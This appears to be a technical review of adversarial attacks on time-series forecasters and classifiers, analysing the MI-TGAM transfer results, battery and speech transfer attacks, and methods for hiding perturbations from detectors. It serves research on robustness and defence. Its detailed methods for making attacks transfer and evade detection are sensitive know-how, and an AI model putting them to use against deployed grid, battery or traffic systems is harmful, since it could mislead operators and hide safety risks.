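MI-TGAM raised the error the most in all twelve cases. Averaged over the four models, the error rose by 10.9% on ETT, 25.7% on electricity and 9.5% on road traffic. Much of the electricity average comes from iTransformer, whose error rose from 0.154 to 0.240, while the other three models' errors rose by between 14.8% and 24.2%.

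In Su and colleagues' results, FGSM, BIM and MI-FGSM, like MI-TGAM, raised the error of every model on every dataset, although these three raised it by only 0.3% against SegRNN on road traffic. This contradicts the paper's statement that only MI-TGAM did so.

### Transfer results

The transfer tests used each of the four models in turn as the surrogate and the other three as targets. The table gives the average percentage degradation in squared error. The last column gives the results for the attack based on Bayesian optimisation.

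| Data | MI-TGAM | Best rival | Bayesian optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETT | 6.48 | 4.31 (MI-FGSM) | 0.95 |
| Electricity | 7.99 | 4.39 (FGSM) | 0.05 |
| Road traffic | 2.09 | 0.58 (FGSM, BIM and MI-FGSM) | −0.95 |

MI-TGAM produced the highest squared error in all 36 combinations of dataset, surrogate and target. It also produced the highest absolute error in all but one combination. The exception was ETT with iTransformer as surrogate and TimesNet as target, where Bayesian optimisation raised the error by 1.1% and MI-TGAM raised it by 0.6%.

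The Bayesian attack is useful as a control because its perturbations seem to hardly depend on the surrogate. Each target's error varied by no more than 0.001 across surrogates. The perturbations therefore act much like random noise, which the older transfer experiments did not test, although their average size is unknown and may be below the full budget.

If the Bayesian attack shows the effect of uninformed changes, its score is a better baseline than the clean error. Measured from that baseline on road traffic, MI-TGAM gains 3.0 points and FGSM 1.5, a ratio of 2.0 instead of 3.6. The ratio to the best rival is about 1.6 on ETT and 1.8 on electricity. MI-TGAM's lead on road traffic looks exceptional mostly because of the low starting point.

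The surrogate mattered as much as the attack. Against iTransformer on electricity, MI-TGAM raised the error by 17.5% with FreTS as the surrogate, by 16.6% with the recurrent SegRNN and by 7.6% with the convolutional TimesNet. TimesNet was also the weaker surrogate against iTransformer on the other two datasets. Mode and Hoque found the opposite in 2020, when a convolutional network was the best surrogate and the recurrent ones were worse. Architecture type alone is evidently a poor guide to how well a surrogate will work.

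In some cases the surrogate's gradients worked better than the target's own. On ETT, MI-TGAM raised iTransformer's error by 8.1% in the white-box attack, but by 9.9% with FreTS as the surrogate and 10.6% with SegRNN. FGSM showed the same pattern. For small changes, no attack can raise the error more than a white-box attack, so iTransformer's gradients must be a poor guide to the effect of changes of up to 10%.

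### How much the random choice costs the rivals

MI-TGAM is the only attack compared that maximises what the test measures, which is the total error when each time stamp has a single change. The other attacks compute changes for each window separately, and the random draw then discards most of them.

The five-step example shows how much this can weaken the attack. At time stamp 3, a random draw gives +ε with probability one third and −ε with probability two thirds. The derivatives sum to +0.2, so the predicted gain averages −0.07ε, and the rival methods would on average reduce the error there. At time stamps 2 and 4, the two windows disagree and the gain averages zero. Over the whole series, the predicted gain from the random choice averages 0.73ε, less than half of TGSM's 1.5ε.

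In general, suppose that a share q of the windows containing a time stamp agree with the sign of the sum. A random draw then keeps a fraction

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

of the gain available at that time stamp. It loses nothing when all the windows agree, half when three quarters agree and everything when they are evenly split.

The published results allow a rough estimate of q. Against SegRNN on ETT, FGSM raised the error by 6.6% and MI-TGAM by 10.6%, a ratio of 0.62. If the loss were nearly linear, this ratio would equal the average of 2q − 1, weighted towards time stamps where the summed gradient is large. About 81% of windows would then agree with the sum, and the random draw alone would explain MI-TGAM's whole lead over FGSM in this case.

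Better rules were easily available. The attacker could use the most common sign across the windows, or the change from the window with the largest gradient. A simpler option is to cut the series into blocks of 96 values, attack each block once and leave the changes in place, so that at least the windows that coincide with a block receive the perturbation computed for them. If MI-TGAM still beat these rules by a wide margin, the case for summing gradients would be stronger.

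### Rivals with separate changes

In one test, Su and colleagues let the other methods change the same observation differently in each window, while MI-TGAM was still limited to one change per time stamp. They used the road traffic data, with TimesNet as the surrogate. The table gives the percentage change in squared error. FGSM, BIM and MI-FGSM share a column because their scores were identical, as were those of ATSG and TCA.

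| Model attacked | FGSM, BIM, MI-FGSM | PGD | ATSG, TCA | ADJM | MI-TGAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesNet (white-box) | 85.88 | 59.57 | 103.66 | 105.25 | 15.48 |
| FreTS | 1.49 | 1.06 | 1.09 | 0.31 | 2.18 |
| SegRNN | −3.03 | −3.31 | −3.03 | −3.49 | −2.69 |
| iTransformer | 2.04 | 1.47 | 1.53 | 0.52 | 3.12 |
| Average of the three targets | 0.17 | −0.26 | −0.14 | −0.89 | 0.87 |

On TimesNet, the other attacks in the table raised the error roughly four to seven times as much as MI-TGAM. Requiring consistency therefore makes a white-box attack much weaker, as the trajectory experiments had already shown. Choosing one change at random for each time stamp had also greatly weakened the other attacks. FGSM raised TimesNet's error by 3.8% under that rule, less than a twentieth of the 85.88% it achieved with separate changes. ADJM fell even further, from 105.25% to 1.2%.

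ADJM did the most white-box damage to TimesNet, but none of the extra damage carried over to other models. Its perturbations lowered the errors of the three target models by 0.89% on average. MI-TGAM was the strongest attack on each target and on average.

MI-TGAM therefore still transfers better when the random draw is removed from its rivals, but its lead is smaller. With the random draw, FGSM changed the errors of the three targets by 0.9%, −3.1% and 1.2%, an average of about −0.3%. MI-TGAM led FGSM by 1.2 points with the draw and by 0.7 points without it, so the draw accounted for roughly two fifths of the lead. These figures come from a single surrogate and dataset, and TimesNet was a weak surrogate on road traffic. The same test with FreTS or SegRNN as the surrogate would be more informative.

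### What one iteration achieves

MI-TGAM makes three changes to FGSM: it sums gradients over windows, repeats the step and adds momentum. The main results do not show how much each change contributes, but a test of the number of iterations, K, partly does. Su and colleagues attacked SegRNN on ETT with K = 1, 5, 10 and 15, and the attack was already close to its peak effect at K = 1. A single iteration has no earlier gradients to accumulate, so MI-TGAM is then the same as TGSM, and the sum over windows must have produced nearly all of the effect in this case.

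This fits the nearly equal results of FGSM, BIM and MI-FGSM on ETT, which suggest that gradient signs seldom changed there. It also weakens one of Su and colleagues' reasons for preferring TGAM to TGSM, that a single step ignores the curvature of the loss.

The result may not extend to iTransformer on electricity, where MI-TGAM had its largest effect. The gradient signs do seem to change there, and the 55.6% rise could depend heavily on iteration. Running TGSM, TGAM without momentum and MI-TGAM on all twelve pairings of model and dataset would show whether it does.

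In two other tests with the same model and data, MI-TGAM's lead grew as the budget rose from 5% to 20%, and the squared error under every attack fell as the window grew from 48 to 120 steps. Su and colleagues attribute this fall to the stabilising effect of a longer history, but a model with a longer history may also forecast better without an attack. Testing whether longer windows resist attacks would require comparing each model's error under attack with its clean error.

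### Small effects and improved forecasts

The effects are modest for an attack that may alter every input value by 10%. After taking square roots to return the error to the units of the data, the average increases in error under transfer are roughly 3% on ETT, 4% on electricity and 1% on road traffic.

On clean ETT data, TimesNet's squared error was 0.446, 18% higher than SegRNN's 0.377. A white-box attack by MI-TGAM raised SegRNN's error only to 0.416, so SegRNN under attack still forecast better than TimesNet did without one. However, an average over the whole test series can hide a few badly wrong forecasts, and those could matter more to a grid operator than a small rise everywhere. Su and colleagues plot one example in which the errors grow at peaks and valleys, but they do not measure how often this happens.

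On road traffic, some attacks improved the forecasts. SegRNN's squared error was 0.694 on clean data. With perturbations from MI-TGAM, it fell to 0.693 when FreTS was the surrogate, 0.685 with iTransformer and 0.675 with TimesNet. The Bayesian attack lowered it to 0.668, so SegRNN seems to forecast this dataset better when its input is slightly disturbed. MI-TGAM's errors were 1.0% to 3.7% higher than the Bayesian attack's, but its attacks still failed in practice because the forecasts were more accurate than on clean data.

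Su and colleagues report one figure for each pairing and no spread over repeated training runs. A SegRNN retrained from a different random start might not benefit from disturbed inputs, and on road traffic that could change the average by more than the 1.5-point gap between MI-TGAM and FGSM.

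## Why accumulated gradients should transfer, and whether they do

Momentum adds up gradients over iterations, TNAI-FGSM also averages them over neighbouring time stamps, and MI-TGAM sums them over overlapping windows. The usual explanation for why such attacks transfer well has four steps:

1. Models trained for the same task share some directions that raise the loss.
2. A surrogate's gradient mixes this shared part with a part of its own.
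3. The surrogate's own part varies more than the shared part between iterations, time stamps or windows.
4. In a sum of many gradients, the shared part therefore adds up while the surrogate's own part partly cancels.

The MI-FGSM team gave an early version of this argument in Kurakin and colleagues' account of the 2017 competition. FGSM "underfits" the surrogate because it assumes a linear loss, while BIM "overfits" it by greedily following the current gradient at every iteration. The team added momentum to stabilise the update direction and ease this trade-off.

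### What forecasters and image classifiers share

In forecasting, the formula for the gradient gives a reason to expect shared directions. For the mean squared error, the gradient at time stamp t is

gₜ = (2/H) · [(ŷ₁ − y₁) · ∂ŷ₁/∂vₜ + … + (ŷ_H − y_H) · ∂ŷ_H/∂vₜ]

When road traffic rises unexpectedly, most forecasters predict too little, so ŷ − y is negative for them. If these models also forecast less traffic after lower readings, lowering the recent readings makes all their forecasts worse. But two accurate models may respond to the same reading in opposite ways, so this condition can fail.

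Image classifiers share perturbation directions that lead away from the correct class, but not ones that lead towards a particular wrong class. The third-placed team in the competition's targeted track used 1,000 images to build ten-iteration attacks on single models and test them on many others. The attacks lowered the other models' accuracy but almost never made them predict the chosen class. Targeted attacks in activity recognition similarly failed to transfer between groups of people.

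### Battery diagnosis: sharing depends on the pair of models

Min, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *Generating imperceptible adversarial examples via low-frequency aware transfer attacks*, tested transfer between seven types of network that sort voltage signals from lithium-ion batteries, each 512 readings long, into three stages of wear. All were trained on the same data and made almost no mistakes without an attack. A successful attack can make a healthy battery look worn, which leads to needless maintenance, or make a worn one look healthy, which can hide a safety risk.

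Their attack, LATA, is PGD with a second loss. At every iteration, a wavelet transform separates the slow changes in the signal from the fast ones. LATA multiplies every pair of slow components to form a matrix A, which describes the overall shape of the signal. The attack then maximises

cross-entropy − 10 · max(‖A − A⁻‖ − ‖A − A⁺‖ + 1, 0)

where A⁺ comes from the original signal and A⁻ from a very different signal at another stage of wear. The second term pushes the slow shape away from the original and towards the other stage.

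All attacks had a budget of 0.1 on signals scaled to between −1 and 1. The iterative attacks took ten steps of 0.02, enough to reach either edge of the budget from any starting point within it. The table gives the average F1 score over the 42 pairs of surrogate and target models, with lower scores meaning stronger attacks. The diverse-input method computes gradients on randomly transformed copies of the input.

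| Attack | Arbitrary wrong stage | Chosen wrong stage |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.621 | 0.617 |
| PGD | 0.621 | 0.667 |
| Translation-invariant method | 0.588 | 0.657 |
| Diverse-input method | 0.628 | 0.674 |
| LATA | 0.539 | 0.542 |

LATA was the strongest attack in 26 of the 42 pairs when any wrong stage counted as a success, and in 33 when the model had to predict a stage the attacker chose. Transfer also improved steadily as Min and colleagues gave the second loss more weight.

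The individual pairs include a large exception. With an arbitrary wrong stage, PGD perturbations built on an LSTM lowered a GRU's F1 score to 0.050, while LATA lowered it only to 0.324. Against a simple feed-forward network, perturbations from the same LSTM left the score at 0.919 with PGD and 0.679 with LATA. The two recurrent networks evidently share much of their gradient, including its fast detail, but the LSTM shares little of it with the feed-forward network. The "shared part" in the argument therefore depends on the pair of models as well as the task.

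The study also tests neighbourhood averaging almost in isolation. The translation-invariant method blurs the gradient, which on a voltage signal means averaging it over neighbouring readings, much as TNAI-FGSM does but without momentum. It beat PGD in 23 of the 42 pairs with an arbitrary wrong stage and in 22 with a chosen one. Blurring strengthened the attack between two dissimilar convolutional networks, WDCNN and TCN, lowering F1 from 0.748 to 0.450, but weakened it from LSTM to GRU, where F1 rose from 0.050 to 0.179. Averaging over neighbours seems to discard detail that helps an attack transfer only when the models are similar.

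LATA's success is weaker evidence that low frequencies transfer better. When Min and colleagues changed the slow components directly, without the matrix, the average F1 score for an arbitrary wrong stage was 0.598. This was a slightly weaker attack than the translation-invariant method, which scored 0.588. LATA also steers each signal towards a real example from another stage, which should affect any accurate model. Applying the same loss to the fast components would show whether the low frequencies matter. The study did not include an attack with momentum.

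### Speech: models that tolerate shuffling

*Time Shuffle* (Deng, Ye and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tested what speech models rely on by cutting recordings into pieces and rearranging them at random. The tests covered nine models, three each for spotting keywords, verifying speakers and transcribing speech. According to the abstract, the models kept 83.7% of their original accuracy. Deng and colleagues conclude that the models rely mainly on short local features and much less on the order in which those features occur.

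They do not explain how they calculated the 83.7%, and the table it is based on combines three measures. The ranges below cover the three models for each task.

| Task and measure | Original | Recording cut into 3 pieces | Each phoneme cut into 3 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords: accuracy | 0.863–0.997 | 0.81–0.98 | 0.71–0.94 |
| Speakers: similarity to the original voice | 1.000 | 0.84–0.99 | 0.73–0.79 |
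| Transcription: word error rate | 0.020–0.029 | not reported | 0.20–0.47 |

Only the keyword figures are accuracies. A speaker-verification system accepts or rejects a voice by comparing its similarity score with a threshold, so a similarity of 0.84 does not mean that the model is right 84% of the time. For transcription, Deng and colleagues shuffled only within phonemes, the individual sounds of a word, so the words stayed in order. The error rate still rose at least tenfold.

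At every iteration, their attack computes the gradient for the recording and for three shuffled copies, then adds the copies' gradients to the recording's with a weight of one third each. With shuffling inside phonemes, this raised the error rates of the two target keyword models from 43.0% and 50.3% under BIM to 56.1% and 58.6%. Word error rates on the two transcription targets rose from 0.124 and 0.158 to 0.245 and 0.263.

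Transfer fell in all three tasks when each shuffled copy had the same weight as the original recording, and using more copies slightly weakened the keyword attack. The new attack also computed four gradients per iteration, while BIM computed one.

A model that tolerates shuffling doesn't need long-range order, but two such models could still rely on different local features. If both studies are right, battery models have in common a reliance on the slow change in voltage, while speech models share a reliance on features shorter than a phoneme. The best width for a temporal neighbourhood would then depend on the task, and a wide average could erase the features that speech models share.

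### The surrogate's own part

The best evidence that a large part of a surrogate's gradient is specific to that surrogate comes from the road traffic test in which Su and colleagues let rival attacks change the same observation differently in each window. MI-TGAM, which differs from MI-FGSM mainly in summing gradients over windows, did far less damage than MI-FGSM to the surrogate but slightly more to the other models. Summing therefore removed mostly the parts of the gradient that affected only the surrogate, as the argument predicts.

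Summing increased the attack's effect on the other models by much less than it reduced the effect on the surrogate. The Bayesian attack, again used as a random-noise baseline, changed the other models' errors by −1.00% on average. Relative to that baseline, summing raised the effect from 1.17 to 1.87 percentage points, an increase of 60%.

### How much a sum can cancel

A simple model shows how much accumulation could help. Write the surrogate's gradient at one time stamp as s + u, where s is the shared part and u is the surrogate's own part. Treat u as normally distributed noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The attack moves the value in the wrong direction for other models when the sum has the opposite sign to s. With N independent gradients, the noise in their average has a standard deviation of σ/√N, so

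P(wrong sign) = Φ(−√N · |s|/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the noise terms have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is instead

σ² · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

This approaches ρσ² rather than zero as N grows. The table gives the chance of a wrong sign when the shared part is half the noise's standard deviation.

| Gradients summed | Independent noise | Noise correlated at 0.5 |
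|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% |
| 4 | 16% | 26% |
| 16 | 2% | 25% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 24% |

If the target model's loss is nearly linear, the attack achieves a fraction 1 − 2P of the gain available from the shared part of the gradient, where P is the probability that a sign is wrong. Summing 16 gradients raises this fraction from 38% to 95% if their noise is independent, but only to 51% if the noise has a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of gradients.

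Correlated noise behaves like a bias fixed in the surrogate plus fresh noise in each gradient. At a correlation of 0.5, half of the noise variance comes from the bias. Summing more gradients doesn't remove the bias, because it is the same in all of them. Adding other surrogates can reduce it if their biases differ. With 16 gradients from each of four surrogates whose biases are independent, the chance of a wrong sign falls to about 8.5%. This may be why, on images, using several surrogates helped about as much as momentum.

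### Overlapping windows are far from independent

Su and colleagues compare overlapping windows to the transformed copies used in image attacks, except that the windows already exist. But neighbouring windows share 95 of their 96 input values and 95 of the 96 future values in the loss, so their gradients are probably strongly correlated. If the correlation between two windows' noise equals the fraction of input values they share, the average correlation over the 96 windows containing a time stamp is two thirds. The 96 gradients are then equivalent to only 1.5 independent ones, and the chance of a wrong sign is still 27%.

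The true correlation may be lower. In the traffic test, requiring one change per time stamp weakened the attack so much that many of TimesNet's gradients must have differed between windows. The correlation probably varies by model and dataset, and it can be measured directly.

Larger transformations should give less correlated gradients. The runner-up in the 2017 competition averaged gradients over several models and randomly distorted copies of each image, without momentum. At the largest budget, the attack fooled an ordinary model that was not among its surrogates 91.7% of the time and two models trained to resist attacks 62.8% and 58.1% of the time. For targeted attacks, however, the runner-up left out the distortions because they severely reduced success even on the surrogates.

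### Early and late gradients

Successive gradients are also correlated, since each is computed one small step from the last. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Neighbourhood Gradient Information*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue from image experiments that gradients near the clean image transfer best, and that later ones fit the surrogate more and more closely. If so, the part of the gradient specific to the surrogate grows as the attack proceeds, rather than fluctuating around zero.

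Guo and colleagues tested this by running extra iterations near the clean image before the attack and keeping the accumulated momentum. One extra iteration clearly improved transfer, and the benefit levelled off after about five. Their full attack collects gradients for five of its ten iterations, then returns to the clean image and builds the perturbation in the other five. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, it fooled Inception v4 61.6% of the time, compared with 45.2% for MI-FGSM. The full attack also computes a second gradient at every iteration, from a copy with about a tenth of the pixels blanked out, so the early gradients may not account for the whole gain.

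These results suggest another explanation for momentum's success: it may help mainly by stopping the attack from following late gradients that suit only the surrogate. Even at μ = 1, the first of ten gradients influences all ten steps, while the last influences only one. This explanation would also account for why FGSM, which uses only the first gradient, sometimes transfers better than BIM. It would not account for why MI-FGSM beats FGSM on images, since for that the later gradients, or the combination of several, must add some benefit.

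### Larger changes within the same budget

A simple calculation shows how much of momentum's advantage over BIM could come from making larger changes to the series. It assumes ten iterations with steps of ε/10. The gradient at each iteration is a constant shared part plus independent noise, and the shared part is half the noise's standard deviation.

| Attack | Average change in the shared direction |
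|---|---|
| BIM | 0.38ε |
| MI-FGSM with μ = 1 | 0.71ε |
| BIM, with every final change stretched to +ε or −ε | 0.78ε |

Momentum nearly doubles BIM's effect, but BIM does better than momentum if the attacker keeps only the sign of each final change and uses the whole budget. In this model, BIM's changes already had the right direction for most values, and momentum's advantage came from the size of the changes. The improvement therefore does not confirm the argument about shared directions.

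FGSM moves every value by the full ε, so no attack with the same budget can make larger changes. MI-FGSM still transferred better than FGSM on images, as did TNAI-FGSM on aircraft signals and MI-TGAM in forecasting. The size of the changes therefore cannot explain their advantage over FGSM, but it could explain much of momentum's advantage over BIM.

### Smoother changes

Averaging gradients over neighbouring time stamps or windows tends to give neighbouring readings similar changes, and this smoothness may itself help the attack transfer. A network that averages pairs of readings in an early layer cancels a change of +ε followed by −ε, but a change of +ε to both readings passes through in full. A smooth perturbation could therefore affect many networks without closely matching the gradient of any of them.

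Even ordinary attacks may transfer partly through slow, low-frequency changes. Kurakin and colleagues mention that image perturbations look like high-frequency noise to people but often have substantial low-frequency components when blurred.

Smoothness also complicates Su and colleagues' evidence that models share weaknesses. They plotted perturbations from four surrogates for three variables in a single window. MI-TGAM's perturbations followed similar paths across the surrogates, but MI-FGSM's did not. They compared the curves only by eye, and smooth curves can look alike by chance. If two unrelated perturbations each keep one sign for blocks of 12 time stamps, each has only eight independent signs in a window of 96, and the two will match on at least six of the eight in about one window in seven.

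The tests of TNAI-FGSM and MI-TGAM also used weak baselines, so combining neighbouring time steps may help less than the results suggest.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would compare BIM, BIM with momentum, BIM with gradients combined over a temporal neighbourhood, and BIM with both. It would test the two kinds of neighbourhood, overlapping windows and neighbouring time stamps, in separate runs. Each attack would use the same number of backward passes, and every final change would be stretched to +ε or −ε so that all perturbations had the same size. If the test windows did not overlap, no random draw would be needed, and the attacks that sum over windows could still use gradients from the overlapping windows in between.

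To control for smoothness, the experimenters could also add each perturbation to a different, randomly chosen window. This would preserve its size and shape but break its connection with the gradient. If the moved perturbations did almost as much damage, smoothness would explain most of the transfer.

The experimenters would also count how often the surrogate's accumulated gradient has the same sign as the target's gradient. Suppose each model's gradient is the sum of a shared part and noise, and the shared part is half the noise's standard deviation. Single gradients from the two models should then agree in sign at 57% of time stamps. Summing 16 of the surrogate's gradients should raise the agreement to 68% if their noise is independent, but only to 60% if the noise has a correlation of 0.5 between gradients.

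Training several copies of each architecture from different random starts would show how much of the disagreement comes from architecture and how much from chance in training. If accumulation raised both sign agreement and transfer when the perturbations were equal in size, that would directly support the argument about shared directions. If scaling up BIM's perturbations removed momentum's advantage, that advantage would have come from the size of its perturbations.

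## Why the perturbations are easy to see and detect

A gradient-sign perturbation often appears on a plotted time series as a sawtooth that jumps between +ε and −ε. Pialla, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues (2023) found in *Time series adversarial attacks* that people can often spot this pattern by eye, and that a neural network can learn to detect it, though less reliably.

### The sawtooth

Because FGSM ignores the size of the gradient, gradients of 0.001 and −0.001 at neighbouring time stamps are enough to change the difference between the two values by 2ε.

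Pialla and colleagues measure the effect with second differences, which are zero wherever the series runs in a straight line:

roughness = average of (xₜ₋₁ − 2xₜ + xₜ₊₁)² over the series

The table applies FGSM with ε = 0.1 to a short stretch of a smooth, normalised series where the gradient's sign alternates.

| Time stamp | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
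| Sign of the gradient | + | − | + | − | + | − |
| Value after FGSM | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.65 |

In the original series every second difference is −0.02, so the roughness is 0.0004. After the attack the second differences alternate between 0.38 and −0.42, which raises the roughness to 0.1604, about 400 times the original value. With three positive signs followed by three negative ones, the roughness would be 0.0204. If all six signs were the same, the whole curve would shift by 0.1 and its roughness would not change.

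FGSM produces the sawtooth pattern in the table without any clipping, although Pialla and colleagues attribute BIM's sawtooth to clipping. They tested an attack that follows the gradient without taking its sign, and its perturbations had spikes and sawtooth patterns even without clipping. The gradient therefore seems to alternate between neighbouring time stamps, and taking the sign makes each alternation as large as the budget allows.

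### Why a plotted line shows what an image hides

An image has many thousands of pixels, and viewers rarely notice a slight error in the brightness of one. A line plot shows each value as a height and joins it to its neighbours, so a small error changes the slope on both sides. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations* (Gu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) compares changing one point in a series to changing a whole row or column of pixels.

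The same perturbation is easier to see where the signal is small. In *Towards undetectable adversarial attack on time series classification*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) plotted a series before and after BIM with ε = 0.1. The altered series roughly kept its trend where the values ranged from 0 to 1, but where they stayed between −0.1 and 0.1, the perturbation was as large as the signal and clearly visible.

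For images, *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) lists several measures of visibility, including signal-to-noise ratio, structural similarity, and tests in which people try to tell altered images from originals. The time series studies below instead use numerical measures and the researchers' own inspection of plots. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) found no established measure of smoothness for adversarial perturbations and proposed two for images, although Pialla and colleagues had already published their own for time series.

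### Smoothed gradient attacks

Pialla and colleagues replaced the sign step with ordinary gradient descent on the perturbation δ. Their gradient method minimises

−D + ‖δ‖₂

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the attack has moved the model's class probabilities, and ‖δ‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the perturbation. The smooth gradient method (SGM) adds a penalty on the difference between neighbouring changes:

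λ · (|δ₁ − δ₂| + |δ₂ − δ₃| + … + |δ_{L−1} − δ_L|)

With λ = 1, the penalty for the alternating perturbation in the example would be 1.0, because it has five jumps of 0.2. For a perturbation with three positive changes followed by three negative ones, it would be 0.2. The penalty depends on the total rise and fall, so a single sharp step adds no more to it than a gradual slope of the same height. SGM can therefore still produce flat stretches separated by steps.

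The comparison used InceptionTime, a convolutional classifier, and all 128 datasets of the UCR archive, a standard collection of time series. SGM produced the smoothest series on average and BIM the roughest. SGM succeeded about as often as BIM overall, with shorter perturbations on most datasets. It succeeded less often than the unsmoothed gradient method on almost all datasets, and raising λ lowered its success further on the two datasets where different values were tested.

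A larger perturbation can be harder to see. In one example from the Beef dataset, SGM's perturbation was larger than those of the other attacks, but it was the only one the researchers could not see in the plot.

### SWAP

Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *SWAP*, reduce the size of the perturbation by changing the model's output as little as possible. Their attack raises the second most likely class just above the first. If the two classes have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the attack aims for

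0.48 · (p₁ + p₂) for the first class and 0.52 · (p₁ + p₂) for the second

and leaves the other classes alone. Probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 would become about 0.43, 0.47 and 0.10. The attack uses gradient descent without the sign and clips every change to ±0.1.

The table gives their averages over the UCR archive, again with InceptionTime as the target. The lengths are Euclidean and cover successful attacks only.

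| Attack | Success (%) | Length of perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 45.2 | 1.98 |
| BIM | 43.5 | 1.13 |
| Gradient method, no penalty | 44.5 | 1.25 |
| Gradient method, length penalty | 37.4 | 0.63 |
| SGM | 32.4 | 0.57 |
| SWAP | 53.4 | 0.77 |
| SWAP, length penalty | 52.3 | 0.54 |

In these results, the smoothness penalty lowers the gradient method's success rate by 5 percentage points. SGM's success rate is also 11 points below BIM's, whereas Pialla and colleagues found the two about equal. The penalty weight does not explain this disagreement, because Dong, Zheng and colleagues used a λ of 0.1, which should have made SGM more successful.

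SWAP with a length penalty succeeded more often than BIM, with perturbations less than half as long. However, Dong, Zheng and colleagues did not measure smoothness, and a short perturbation can still be jagged. They also tested SWAP only with white-box access. An attack that stops just past one model's decision boundary may transfer poorly, because another model's boundary will lie somewhere else.

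### Detecting perturbed series

A defender can screen inputs before they reach the model. Pialla and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to tell original series from perturbed ones. Half of the series were perturbed, so guessing would be 50% accurate. The network's accuracy was 61.99% against BIM and 54.53% against SGM. Smoothing made the perturbations harder to detect, but even BIM was hard for this detector to recognise.

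Detectors that use hand-picked features do better. Kim and colleagues trained a support vector machine on two measures of irregularity. Sample entropy is high when similar stretches of the series are often followed by different values. Detrended fluctuation analysis measures how far the running total of the series strays from straight lines fitted to short sections of it. In one example, BIM raised the sample entropy from 0.08 to 0.30.

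Their own attack, the trend-adaptive interval attack, adds two steps to BIM:

- **A local limit.** The attack computes the standard deviation of each stretch of five values and lowers the limit on changes in quiet stretches. Where the standard deviation is a tenth of the series' maximum, a budget of 0.1 becomes 0.01. The attack penalises changes above this limit once the model's prediction is wrong.
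- **A choice of intervals.** The attack adds up the gradients in each stretch of five values and perturbs only stretches where the sum is large. If it has not succeeded halfway through its iterations, it gradually lowers the threshold.

TNAI-FGSM uses a sum of gradients over neighbouring time steps to choose the direction of its changes, whereas this attack uses such a sum only to choose where to make them. Gradients with alternating signs cancel in the sum, so this attack tends to avoid the stretches most likely to produce a sawtooth.

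Each pair in the table gives two percentages, averaged over 55 UCR datasets. The first is the detector's accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The second is the attack's success rate when a detector trained on all three attacks screens the inputs.

| Model attacked | FGSM | BIM | Trend-adaptive interval attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 88 / 6 | 87 / 7 | 62 / 41 |
| CNN | 87 / 6 | 81 / 16 | 64 / 53 |
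| LSTM | 85 / 6 | 78 / 15 | 61 / 44 |

Without a detector, the new attack succeeded about as often as BIM, so avoiding detection had little effect on its success rate. Most of the improvement in avoiding detection came from choosing intervals. On the CNN, this alone lowered the detector's accuracy from 81% to 65%, and adding the local limit lowered it only to 64%. In the example above, the attack changed five of the 128 values and left the sample entropy at 0.08.

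BlackTreeS, an earlier attack, also makes its perturbations harder to notice by changing few values. Ding, Zhang and colleagues designed it for an attacker who can only query the target model (*Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Classification*, 2023). It divides the series into regions, slightly changes each one and measures how much the model's output changes. It then splits the most influential regions into smaller ones until it reaches single positions, and estimates the gradient separately for each. By default, it changes at most 100 positions.

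On UWave, a dataset of hand gestures, BlackTreeS succeeded against an LSTM on 27.3% of the 88 test series, and an autoencoder detected 6.8% of its perturbed series. Against the same LSTM, the gradient-sign attack FGSM succeeded 11.4% of the time and was detected 37.5% of the time, while PGD succeeded 21.6% of the time and was detected 27.3% of the time. The difference in detection was much larger with AutoZOOM, which succeeded 19.3% of the time and was detected 90.9% of the time. However, AutoZOOM is a black-box attack that estimates gradients by adding random changes to the whole series at once, so that comparison does not show how much BlackTreeS improves on gradient-sign attacks.

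The gradient-sign attacks also did unusually well against the LSTM. Across five models, the autoencoder detected an average of 68.6% of FGSM's perturbed series, 59.8% of PGD's and 14.3% of BlackTreeS's. Ding and colleagues also tried a transfer attack, using a surrogate trained to imitate the target's predictions. This attack produced the chosen class only 10.9% of the time, and the autoencoder detected 99.8% of its perturbed series.

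The position search matters as well as the number of positions. When Ding and colleagues chose the same number of positions at random, the average success rate on UWave fell from 57.5% to 27.5% and the detection rate rose from 14.3% to 49.8%. They do not report how many unaltered series the autoencoder flagged, which a defender would need to know before using it.

### High or low frequencies

SFAttack, the method of Gu and colleagues, also concentrates its changes in part of the series. It finds a shapelet, a stretch that distinguishes one class well from the others, and makes much smaller changes outside it. It then uses a discrete cosine transform to split the perturbation into waves of different frequencies, removes those with periods longer than eight time steps, and enlarges the rest to restore the perturbation's original overall size.

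Gu and colleagues tested SFAttack on three datasets and three classifiers. Averaged over the nine pairings, it succeeded 83.1% of the time, compared with 78.2% for BIM. Its perturbations were about 24% shorter than BIM's, and their low-frequency part was about half as large. The absolute lengths are hard to interpret because, in one test, FGSM's perturbations of heartbeat recordings have a length of 15.8, which at ε = 0.25 would require series of about 4,000 values.

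In a test on heartbeat data with InceptionTime, deleting the slow waves left the success rate almost unchanged, moving it from 82.5% to 82.6%. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Correlation Analysis of Adversarial Attack in Time Series Classification*, obtained a similar result on the UCR archive by adding a penalty on low frequencies to SWAP. With InceptionTime, the success rate stayed at about 74% while the average length of the perturbation fell from 1.06 to 0.74. The pattern was the same for the other four models.

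These results seem to conflict with the battery study by Min and colleagues, whose attack transferred better when it targeted slow changes in the signal. But Gu and colleagues and Li and colleagues tested only white-box attacks. The explanation may be that fast changes fool one known model most efficiently, but slow changes affect more models.

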